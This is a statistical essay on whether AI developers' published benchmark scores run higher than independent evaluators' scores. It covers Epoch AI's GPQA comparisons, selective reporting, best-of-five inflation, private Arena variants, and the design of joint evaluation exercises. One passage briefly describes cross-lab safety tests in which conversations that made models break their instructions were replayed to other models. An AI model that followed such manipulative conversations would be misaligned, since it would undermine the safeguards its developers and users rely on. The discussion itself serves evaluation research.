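The p-values come from a separate z-test for each model, which divides the gap by the standard error. For GPT-5, z is 1.2/2.2, or 0.55, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time. No gap was significant at the 5% level, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by majority voting (asking a model each question many times and grading only its most common answer).

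These tests could miss a large offset. The standard error is 2.7 points, so a gap has to exceed 5.3 points to be significant, and a developer whose scores were 5 points too high would go undetected more than half the time.

Mistral AI had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from a third-party evaluator that the company had endorsed. Mistral AI's gap is therefore the difference between two outside evaluators' scores, and it is weak evidence of how the company runs benchmarks. The gap may also be out of date, because Epoch AI's page for the model lists 49%, which would reduce it from −2.7 to about −0.4.

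The Claude row appears to combine two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) gives 74.9% as the score of the earlier Claude Opus 4 without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The published score for Opus 4.1 was 80.9%, according to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1*, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* states that this benchmark was run with extended thinking. If the table used 80.9%, the gap would be 7.7 points and the p-value 0.016. Extended thinking would probably account for most of that gap, since the independent score of 73.2% is close to the earlier model's score without it. So the finding of no significant gap depends partly on which published score the analyst enters.

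### Fitting the model

The eight gaps take the place of the laboratories' results. The model for developer k's gap is

x_k = δ + d_k + ε_k, with d_k ~ N(0, τ²) and ε_k ~ N(0, u_k²),

where u_k is the standard error in the table. As before, developer k's offset is the average offset, δ, plus the developer's departure from it, d_k.

If τ = 0, every developer has the same offset, and each gap has weight 1/u_k², from 0.098 for Claude and R1 to 0.25 for Grok. The weights add up to 1.202 and the weighted gaps to 0.798, so the estimate of δ is 0.798/1.202, or +0.66 points, with a standard error of 1/√1.202, or 0.91. The 95% interval is −1.1 to +2.5.

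This estimate is already more informative than the separate tests. An average offset of 5 points, the size of Donahue's average gap, would be almost five standard errors away from it. So if the independent scores are sound, the developers' scores on this benchmark are not 5 points too high on average. A smaller average offset in either direction is still possible.

The heterogeneity statistic Q is 2.5, well below the 7 expected if the developers all had the same offset, so the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ is zero. But the relative likelihood shows that many other values of τ also fit the data. This is the probability of the eight gaps at each τ divided by their probability at τ = 0, after integrating out δ.

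| τ | Relative likelihood | δ (standard error) | Llama's estimated offset | 95% interval for Llama's offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.66 (0.91) | +0.7 | −1.1 to +2.5 |
| 1 | 0.72 | +0.66 (0.98) | +0.9 | −1.6 to +3.4 |
| 2 | 0.31 | +0.66 (1.17) | +1.4 | −2.1 to +4.9 |
| 5 | 0.013 | +0.66 (2.01) | +2.3 | −2.6 to +7.2 |

The data are strong evidence against a τ of 5, but a τ of 2 is still about a third as likely as a τ of zero. If τ were 2, offsets two points above or below the average would be common. At that value, the eight estimated offsets range from −0.5 for Mistral to +1.4 for Llama. Llama's interval includes zero at every τ in the table.

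A full Bayesian analysis averages over the possible values of τ. With a flat prior on τ, τ has a posterior median of 0.9 and a 95% probability of being below 3.2, and Llama's estimated offset is +1.0. Röver warns that a flat prior can give too much weight to unreasonably large values. A half-normal prior with a scale of 1 lowers the 95% limit to 1.6 and Llama's offset to +0.8. That prior's own 95% limit is 2.0, so the eight gaps add little information about τ. The choice of prior affects the upper limit on τ but hardly changes Llama's estimated offset.

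The best-known example of this model also has eight groups. In a post on Gelman's blog, Phil (2014) describes Donald Rubin's analysis of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at eight schools. School A's pupils gained an estimated 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and a test could not reject the hypothesis that coaching raised scores by the same 8 points at every school. As with the eight developers, that result is a poor reason to assume there are no differences. Rubin accepted neither 28 nor 8 as the best estimate for School A. The hierarchical model gave about 10, with a 50% probability that the effect was between 7 and 16.

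### Standard errors that are too wide

If the standard errors are right, Q would be 2.5 or less only about 7% of the time, even if all the developers had the same offset. Without the Mistral row, the mean gap is +1.1 (standard error 0.97) and Q is 0.77 on 6 degrees of freedom. A Q that low would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. The seven remaining gaps agree much better than their stated uncertainties predict, which is the opposite of dark uncertainty.

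The most likely reason is that the standard errors include the uncertainty from sampling the questions. This uncertainty cancels in the gap, as in the paired-items calculation, because both parties used the same 198 questions. The standard errors appear to follow the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which includes it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this uncertainty data noise, and uses the term prediction noise for the rest, which comes from inconsistency in the model's answers.

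The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of the prediction noise. In Miller's method, with K runs of n questions, the squared standard error is

SE² = (V + v/K)/(n − 1),

where V is the variance between questions in the model's chance of a correct answer, and v is the average within-item variance. For right-or-wrong answers, V + v = p(1 − p), where p is the score. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

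v = [p(1 − p) − (n − 1)SE²]/(1 − 1/K).

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-5, p(1 − p) is 0.131 and 197 × 0.022² is 0.095. Dividing the difference, 0.036, by 1 − 1/16, or 0.9375, gives a v of about 0.04. The same calculation gives about 0.04 for Grok, 0.07 for Llama and Qwen, and 0.11 for Mistral.

It fails for Claude, R1 and Gemini, whose independent scores probably come from one run each. Their standard errors are as large as a single run would give, and their scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 198 (145, 142 and 168).

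The z-tests also leave out the prediction noise in the developer's own score, which depends on how many runs the developer averaged. The next table shows the standard error of the gap for the other five models, with 16 independent runs and a self-reported score based on either one run or 16.

| Model | Gap | Standard error in the z-test | With 1 run by the developer | With 16 runs by the developer |
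|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Llama's gap is 1.4 standard errors from zero if Meta ran the benchmark once. If Meta averaged 16 runs, the gap is about four standard errors from zero, which chance could hardly explain.

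The refit of the model to all eight gaps assumes that v is 32% of p(1 − p) for Claude, R1 and Gemini, about the same share as for GPT-5, Grok, Llama and Qwen. If each self-reported score came from a single run, Q is 3.7, the estimate of τ is still zero and the average offset is +0.8 (standard error 0.7). If each score came from 16 runs, Q is 28, the estimate of τ is 1.3 and Llama's estimated offset is +2.4, with a 95% interval of about +1.2 to +3.5 if τ is taken as known.

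Much of that second result depends on the doubtful Mistral row. Without it, Q falls to 9.9 on 6 degrees of freedom and τ to 0.6, while the average offset rises to +1.2 (standard error 0.4). The same scores could therefore show no detectable offset, or show that developers' scores are about a point higher than the independent ones. The conclusion depends on the number of runs behind the self-reported scores, which the table does not include.

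Q could also be low because Epoch AI looked harder for faults when its score fell short of the developer's. This would make the two scores agree too closely and pull the estimated offsets towards zero, and no correction to the standard errors would reveal it.

### The evaluator's own offset

Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison cannot detect systematic bias in its own method. In the model, δ is the developers' average offset minus the independent evaluator's. If the independent runs scored every model one point too low, the estimate of +0.66 would correspond to a true average offset of −0.34 for the developers.

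Some evidence suggests that such an offset could exist. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer that isn't in the required format, "Answer:" followed by a letter. Under this rule, Yi-34B-Chat, an early open-weight model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, although random guessing among four choices would give 25%. Leading models rarely fail this badly, but one that breaks the format on 1% of the questions it would otherwise get right loses almost a percentage point.

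Llama 4 itself lost points this way with another evaluator. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis raised Llama 4's GPQA Diamond and MMLU Pro scores after it began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A". An analyst who had used the earlier scores would have attributed the missing points to generous testing by Meta.

The gap for one model also depends on who provides the reference score. A user on Google's developer forum reported in *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results* that Gemini models scored 3 to 4 points below Google's figures, both at Artificial Analysis and in the user's own runs with an OpenAI harness. One of those figures, 86.4%, is also in the table, where the gap is only 1.6 points. A forum post is weak evidence, but a difference of 2 points between outside evaluators is as large as most of the gaps in the table.

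If the evaluator's offset has a prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the developers' average offset rises from 0.91 to √(0.91² + 2²), or 2.2, and its 95% interval becomes −3.6 to +5.0. Adding developers would not bring the standard error below 2, because every gap uses the same evaluator. The evaluator's offset would not affect comparisons between developers if it were the same for every model. An offset caused by a strict format rule would probably vary, because some models follow instructions better than others.

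### A habit or an accident

With one model per developer, d_k includes both the developer's usual practice and anything unusual about that model's evaluation. For example, the developer might have used a better prompt for that release, or the outside evaluator might have had trouble with the model's API.

Gaps can vary widely between one company's models. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the 10-point gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. The table includes only each developer's best model, so it lists a gap of 1.7 points for Anthropic.

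We can represent this by splitting τ² into a variance for developers' habits and a variance for accidents that affect one model. If each variance is 2, τ stays at 2. With the standard error in the table, Llama's total offset is still +1.4, but only half of its departure from the average is attributed to Meta's habits, so the best prediction for the gap of Meta's next model is +1.0. Even unlimited runs of Llama 4 Maverick would not show how much of its offset comes from habit and how much from accident, because both are the same in every run.

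More models would. With m models from one developer, the shrinkage factor for its habit is

h²/(h² + (a² + u²)/m),

where h² is the variance of habits and a² that of accidents. For h² = a² = 2 and u = 2.8, the factor rises from 0.17 with one model to 0.67 with ten. Without several models per developer, the data can't determine h² and a² separately, so the equal split in this example is only an assumption.

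### What item-level data would add

Epoch AI already stores the prompt, response and score for every question and displays them in its public log viewer. Matching records from the developers would supply the other half of the item-level data and resolve several of the uncertainties above.

Question-level results would show how many runs each developer averaged and how inconsistent the model's answers were, so nobody would have to infer v from rounded standard errors. Repeated overall scores are a poor substitute. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate of prediction noise from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual answers. Wang therefore asks leaderboard maintainers to release question-level results, ideally with several answers to each question.

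Item-level records would also help locate the cause of a gap. Each question is worth about half a point, so Llama's 2.8 points amount to between five and six questions. If the developer's runs always got the same six questions right and the independent runs always got them wrong, an analyst could read the answers and check whether a marking rule caused the difference. A small increase spread over many questions would point instead to the prompt, the temperature or the amount of reasoning.

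The gain in precision would be large. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a comparison will detect 80% of the time, using a 5% significance level:

2.8 × √[(ω² + v_A/K_A + v_B/K_B)/n].

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two sides' chances of a correct answer. In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions, with ω² = 1/9 and v = 1/6 for each model. Running each model ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

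When two evaluators run the same model, ω² is zero unless they treat particular questions differently. If it is zero and each evaluator does ten runs, the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 points for v = 1/6 and 1.8 points for v of about 0.04, the estimate for GPT-5 and Grok. For Llama's v of 0.07 it is 2.4 points, so a single benchmark would be enough to detect a gap as large as Llama's, which is 2.8 points in the table.

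## How does selective reporting distort the estimate?

A very precise comparison can still mislead if the developer published its score because it was high. Before a release, a developer can try several versions of a model, several settings and dozens of benchmarks, and then choose which results to publish. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues reviewed the system cards that some of the largest developers issue with new models. They found very little about why the developers had selected the reported benchmarks or whether they had run others. Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all results come from only one party, so a developer's score can seldom be checked against an outside one.

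### Scores that are missing for a reason

Data are missing at random if, given the observed data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. For example, a developer may have no score on a benchmark that came out after its model. The analyst knows both dates, and a low score is no more likely to be missing than a high one. Data are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the missing value after accounting for the observed data, as when a developer withholds a score because it is low.

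The hierarchical model assumes that random errors average zero, and selective reporting can break that assumption. Suppose a developer's true offset is zero and its scores have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it publishes a score only when the error is positive, perhaps because only those scores beat a rival's, the errors in its published scores average 0.80 × 2, or 1.6 points.

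Shrinkage doesn't correct this 1.6-point bias, because it allows only for noise. If offsets are centred on zero with τ = 2, and the outside scores are exact, the estimated offset averages 0.8 points after one published score, 1.5 after ten and nearly 1.6 after a hundred. More scores therefore move the estimate further from the true value of zero. With ten scores, the typical 95% interval is 0.3 to 2.6, which excludes zero. If every developer selects its scores this way, the average offset, δ, also rises by 1.6 points, so shrinkage pulls each estimate towards an inflated average.

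Developers may also choose benchmarks on which their models really are strong. This doesn't bias the comparison in a matched pair, because the model's strength affects both scores equally, but it can bias the estimate when the benchmarks differ. Suppose a model scores 5 points higher than its overall ability would predict on the benchmarks its developer publishes, and 5 points lower on those an outside evaluator runs. A statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability could then estimate a developer offset of 10 points, even if both evaluators would get the same score on every benchmark.

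### The best of five

Suppose a developer runs a benchmark with five equally good configurations, such as five prompts, and publishes the highest score. The scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If Φ(z) is the probability that one score is less than z standard deviations above the mean, the probability that all five scores are below that level is Φ(z)⁵. Under this distribution, the highest score averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score is too high by an average of 1.16 × 2 ≈ 2.3 points.

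| Configurations tried | Average of the best, in standard deviations | Inflation if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The developer did nothing unusual in any single run, but its published scores will on average be 2.3 points higher than an outside evaluator's. An analyst who had all five scores would find no difference on average. The 2.3 points therefore belong in the developer's offset if the offset is meant to describe how it reports scores, but not if it is meant to describe only how it runs the evaluation. The gaps in Epoch AI's table come from published scores, so estimates based on them combine the effects of running and reporting.

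If some configurations really are better than others, part of the gain will remain on a rerun. When real differences and chance contribute equally to the variance, half of the 2.3 points remains, and that half counts as part of running practice, like any other choice of prompt. The developer can also reduce the part due to chance by averaging repeated runs. With 16 runs of each configuration, the inflation from reporting the best of five equally good ones falls from 2.3 points to 0.6.

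Publishing the best score also makes the results look more consistent, because the highest of five scores varies only two-thirds as much as a single score. If all developers did this, δ would rise while the scatter between their gaps fell. Epoch AI's eight gaps have unusually little scatter, but their average is too uncertain to show whether developers selected scores this way.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

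In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers and the votes determine each model's rating. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that some developers tested many variants of a model in private and could publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for vision models.

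To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

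Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrived. It also said that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, that any developer could test variants if Arena had the capacity, and that helping developers find their best model was good.

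The overlap between the intervals doesn't rebut the criticism, because a developer still gains by publishing the higher of two ratings that differ only by chance. Each copy's rating had a standard error of about 11 points. By the calculation above, the better of two such ratings is too high by 6 points on average, and the best of 27 by 22 points. Arena's figure of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how precise the ratings are when the developer chooses which one to publish.

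Fresh votes do reduce the bias, as Arena says. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena promised to mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. But if the rating combines those votes with 2,000 cast before the developer chose a variant, half of the bias remains when Arena removes the provisional label.

The published variant may also differ from the model the public gets. The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and that the unoptimised Maverick model did much worse. New votes would not remove this difference, because the two versions were different models.

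A developer's choices can inflate third-party scores, such as Arena's ratings, as well as the scores it reports itself. An analyst who used an inflated rating as the independent reference would underestimate the effect of the developer's reporting practice.

### The benchmarks that developers highlight

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were mentioned by only one developer, and 38.5% were mentioned for only one model. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they tested their own models on.

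With so little overlap, an analyst can compare developers' offsets on only a few benchmarks, and the most popular ones may not be typical. GPQA Diamond, the second most popular overall, is the benchmark on which developers' scores match independent ones closely. Baack and colleagues studied public announcements and excluded model cards, so a benchmark's absence from their data doesn't mean that the developer ran the test, let alone scored poorly on it.

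*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides some evidence against widespread benchmark selection. It estimates models' capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported and ten that they had not. Estimated capabilities were slightly higher on the reported benchmarks, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the analysis counts a benchmark as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. It could therefore detect a tendency that developers share, but would probably miss a developer that picks the benchmarks on which its own model does best.

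### DeepSeek V4 on two sets of benchmarks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* in May 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's own scores show where the difference arises.

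| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last three benchmarks, on which its model was 14 to 17 points behind. Yet CAISI reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA Diamond. So a developer's offset on a benchmark can be close to zero even when its choice of benchmarks makes its model look several months more advanced.

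DeepSeek could not have reported a score on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not made public. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public either. Contamination, or training for well-known public tests, could also make a model do worse on private tests than on public ones. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that DeepSeek hid three bad results.

The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's choices. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, so the single cybersecurity benchmark counted as much as three mathematics benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 did well. CAISI committed in advance to the full set of benchmarks used for the estimate, so it could not have chosen them for their results. However, its chart of benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report includes only those on which the model lagged.

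### Corrections and what they assume

**Selection models** estimate the decision to publish together with the score. The economist James Heckman introduced the standard version in 1979, and Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, adapts it to machine learning. Its formula for the average error in the published scores is

ρσλ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and ρ is their correlation with the unobserved reasons for publishing. The factor λ is larger when publication is less likely. For the developer that published only its lucky half, λ is 0.80, ρ is 1 and σ is 2, which gives the same 1.6 points as before.

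To estimate ρ reliably without seeing the unpublished scores, the analyst needs an instrument, something that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself. Howe tested the method on simulated data with strong selection, using 90% intervals for the kinds of cases that selection had made rare. With an instrument, the intervals contained 88.9% of the outcomes. Without one, the intervals from a version of the method that fits the two equations in turn contained only 40.3%. Reweighting the published data gave 43.1%, even though Howe used the exact probabilities of selection.

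Howe then applied a selection model to public tables of benchmark results, without an instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, which suggests that the data could not determine it. Howe proposes page limits at publication venues and benchmark release dates as possible instruments. Release dates seem doubtful for language models, because older benchmarks are more likely to be in their training data, which affects the scores.

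**Sensitivity bounds** show how much selection it would take to change the conclusion. Llama 4 Maverick's gap on GPQA Diamond was 2.8 points, and single runs of that model vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Subtracting the expected inflation leaves a gap of 1.7 points if the published score was the better of two runs, 0.6 if it was the best of five, and none if it was the best of nine. There is no evidence that Meta selected its score this way. The calculation requires the size of the chance variation and a judgement about how many attempts are plausible.

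When a developer withholds benchmarks, the analyst has to assume a range for their gaps. If six published gaps average 3 points and each of four withheld gaps could be anywhere from −5 to +5 points, the average of all ten is between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

**Registration in advance** commits an evaluator to its benchmarks, settings and analysis before it sees the results. Carro and colleagues propose it for AI evaluations because it makes departures from the plan visible. It works only if the evaluator registers before seeing any results and then reports everything it registered. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because researchers can easily try many settings until one works. Its template therefore calls for researchers to disclose their trial runs.

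Developers have access to their models before anyone else, so they could test first and register their plan afterwards. Registering before the model exists prevents this. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 models with 11 configurations, registered the configurations and the rules for choosing future models, and later applied the same plan to six models released after the registration date.

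**A fixed list of benchmarks** prevents developers from choosing which tests to report, as long as every developer runs the whole list and publishes every result. The list must also represent the abilities that readers care about, as the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 illustrates. A developer could still try five prompts on each benchmark and publish the best score, so the rules would also have to fix the settings and the number of runs. Singh and colleagues recommend a similar rule that would make the score of every variant submitted to Chatbot Arena permanently public.

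### Outside evaluators also choose

Independent evaluators choose which models, benchmarks and settings to use, and they may look for the settings in which a model performs best. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists such "capability elicitation experiments" as part of designing an evaluation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses Epoch AI's collection of scores and takes the highest score when a model has results under several settings. Comparing a developer's best result with an outside evaluator's best result could hide the fact that both selected their results.

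Reruns can also hide an offset. CAISI sensibly reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score to rule out errors in its own setup. Suppose, though, that a developer's scores are 3 points too high, and an outside evaluator's single run has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the evaluator repeats any run that falls more than 3 points below the developer's score and keeps the second result, the average gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.2. If it keeps repeating the run until the gap is 3 points or less, the average gap shrinks to 1.4.

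## What test would settle whether a developer's runs differ?

Developers and outside evaluators produced the existing scores for their own purposes, and they often report only some of their runs. A planned comparison could require every participant to run the same models on the same items and report every result. No group of AI developers appears to have done this. The closest precedents are three joint exercises by government institutes and an exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

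### Three joint exercises by government institutes

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests | Differences between institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | US, UK and Singapore | Up to 6.5 points on one benchmark and 9.4 on another |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Singapore in ten languages, Japan and Australia in one each, UK for cybersecurity | None in the main findings |
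| July 2025 | Unnamed models, two in each part | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK, EU and Australia for cybersecurity | No scores by institute |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began with a pilot on one open-weight model from Meta. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The UK, US and Singapore institutes all put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Singapore still measured only 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The institutes shared their code and transcripts, and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

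The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, or about 21 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions. Their stated uncertainties were 0.6 and 0.5 points, so the gap would be about two standard errors if the errors were independent. But those uncertainties match the usual formula for a single pass, which overstates the uncertainty of the difference between two scores on the same questions. The remaining gap is therefore harder to attribute to chance than the two-standard-error figure suggests.

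On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US institute optimised its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.7. Singapore got 77.5 and the UK 73.3 with basic instructions. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but with only three institutes, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying spread runs from about 2.5 to 30 points. The pilot also covered only one model and two benchmarks, so it can't show which differences an institute would repeat elsewhere.

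*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2025 exercise that tested how well models' safeguards work in ten languages. Australia and Japan repeated Singapore's tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This directly checked whether two institutes get the same result, but the main findings don't include the paired scores. The published results come from a single run in each language.

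Each institute also judged the answers in one to three languages, so differences in scores between institutes could reflect either their strictness or the quality of the safeguards in those languages. For example, French and English annotators disagreed about whether similar answers on defeating copyright protection were detailed enough to be usable. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so strictness was probably a minor cause. Measuring strictness would have required every institute to judge some of the same answers independently.

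Only the UK ran the cybersecurity tests in February, so its results could not be compared with another evaluator's. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing on prompts before these tests saved time that the institutes might otherwise have spent reconciling their results, as they had in the pilot.

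The third exercise came closest to a usable design. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names its AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open-weight models on 40 hacking tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode. Their common baseline had ten attempts at each task, a fixed temperature and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each institute then varied different settings.

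If all three institutes ran the whole baseline, those runs could be used to estimate each institute's offset. But the report gives no scores by institute. Seah and colleagues analysed the results with HiBayES, using terms for the model, benchmark, task, token use, tools, prompt and temperature, but none for the institute. Since the institutes varied different settings, some of an institute's offset could appear as an effect of the setting it varied.

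The baseline runs would also detect only large offsets. With two of the alternative prompts, Intercode scores had standard deviations of 4.5 and 5.5 points across passes. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two institutes' ten-run averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/10), or 2.2 points. A comparison on one model would then need an offset of about 6 points to detect it 80% of the time.

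Faults in the test environment complicate the comparison further. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. In one Intercode task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. That mistake would cancel out in a comparison between institutes, because they would all have used the same instructions. But a network fault that kept the agent from downloading a file might affect only one institute, and could be mistaken for an offset.

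None of the three exercises published enough repeated results to estimate an evaluator effect. The network has since focused mainly on guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul and plans for further guidance on agents, but no fourth exercise.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published results from its internal safety tests of Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and four of its own models. Anthropic assessed OpenAI's models in the same exchange, and its *Alignment Science Blog* lists the findings. Unlike the institutes' exercises, this exchange had developers testing their rivals' models.

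The two companies used different tests, however. Suppose OpenAI's model scores 10 points higher than Anthropic's on OpenAI's tests, but only 4 points higher on Anthropic's tests. If both companies had used the same items, the 6-point difference would be the sum of their own-model effects, as in any crossed design. With different items, it could equally mean that OpenAI's tests cover more of what its model does well.

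The choice of tests can also work against a company's own models. For one OpenAI test, human testers searched for conversations that made particular models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to other models. Suppose two models each fall for 20% of such conversations, independently of each other. If the testers keep only the conversations that worked on the first model, it will fail most of the test while the second fails about 20%. OpenAI says the examples targeted its own models and that this test does not allow a strict comparison.

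OpenAI also warns that its familiarity with its own models makes a fair comparison difficult, which is one way an own-model effect can arise. Its automatic grader also made errors, and in one scenario Claude seemed easier to manipulate than OpenAI's o3 until OpenAI allowed for them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models better than general chat models at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. This broad agreement is useful for safety research but can't reveal an offset of a few points.

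With common items, an analyst can at least separate the effects. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), AI judges from four providers assessed the same models. With each judge's leniency towards other models subtracted, the judge from GPT-5.5's own provider credited it 11 percentage points more often. A regression estimated the effect at 0.52 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 1.35. The design can identify the effect, but this study had too little data to exclude zero.

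### A proficiency test for evaluators

In proficiency testing, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, which measure them in their usual way and report back before they see one another's results. The organiser gives each laboratory a score,

z = (x − X)/σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and σ is a spread that the organiser chose in advance as acceptable. By convention, a z between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and 3 or more calls for action. If the organiser of an AI comparison set σ at 2 points, a developer whose scores were 5 points above the assigned value would have a z of 2.5.

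A comparison of this kind could include four developers and six outside evaluators.

| Part of the design | Specification |
|---|---|
| Models | Eight fixed open-weight checkpoints, two from each developer |
| Items | Ten benchmarks, with unpublished items that are the same for everyone |
| Runs | Several per benchmark, all of them reported |
| Usual-practice arm | Each evaluator uses its own prompts, settings and scaffold |
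| Prescribed arm | Each evaluator runs the organiser's harness on its own computers |
| Records | Every transcript and mark, with the settings |

A checksum can confirm that all evaluators have the same model files, but not that their servers run the model correctly. For the prescribed arm, the organiser would therefore also fix the numerical precision and the template that formats prompts. Each evaluator would run a few dozen trial prompts, and the organiser would check that the model assigned nearly the same next-word probabilities for every evaluator.

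These trial prompts would replace a common check that makes results less independent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to confirm on a small set of items that their results broadly match developers' published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. Evaluators using unpublished items would have no earlier score to match.

Evaluators would submit results from the usual-practice arm before receiving the harness prescribed for the other arm, so that it couldn't influence their choices. Some would want to tune their prompts first. The network suggests tuning on 70–80% of a benchmark's items and reporting results on the rest. That would leave about 50 of the 198 items for the comparison and double the standard error, so the organiser should supply separate items for tuning.

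**Marking.** The organiser would also re-mark every transcript with a single answer-checker. The difference between an evaluator's marks and the organiser's would show how much of that evaluator's offset comes from marking. In the GSM8K pilot, this would have separated the faults in answer extraction from the effect of cutting the model's reasoning short.

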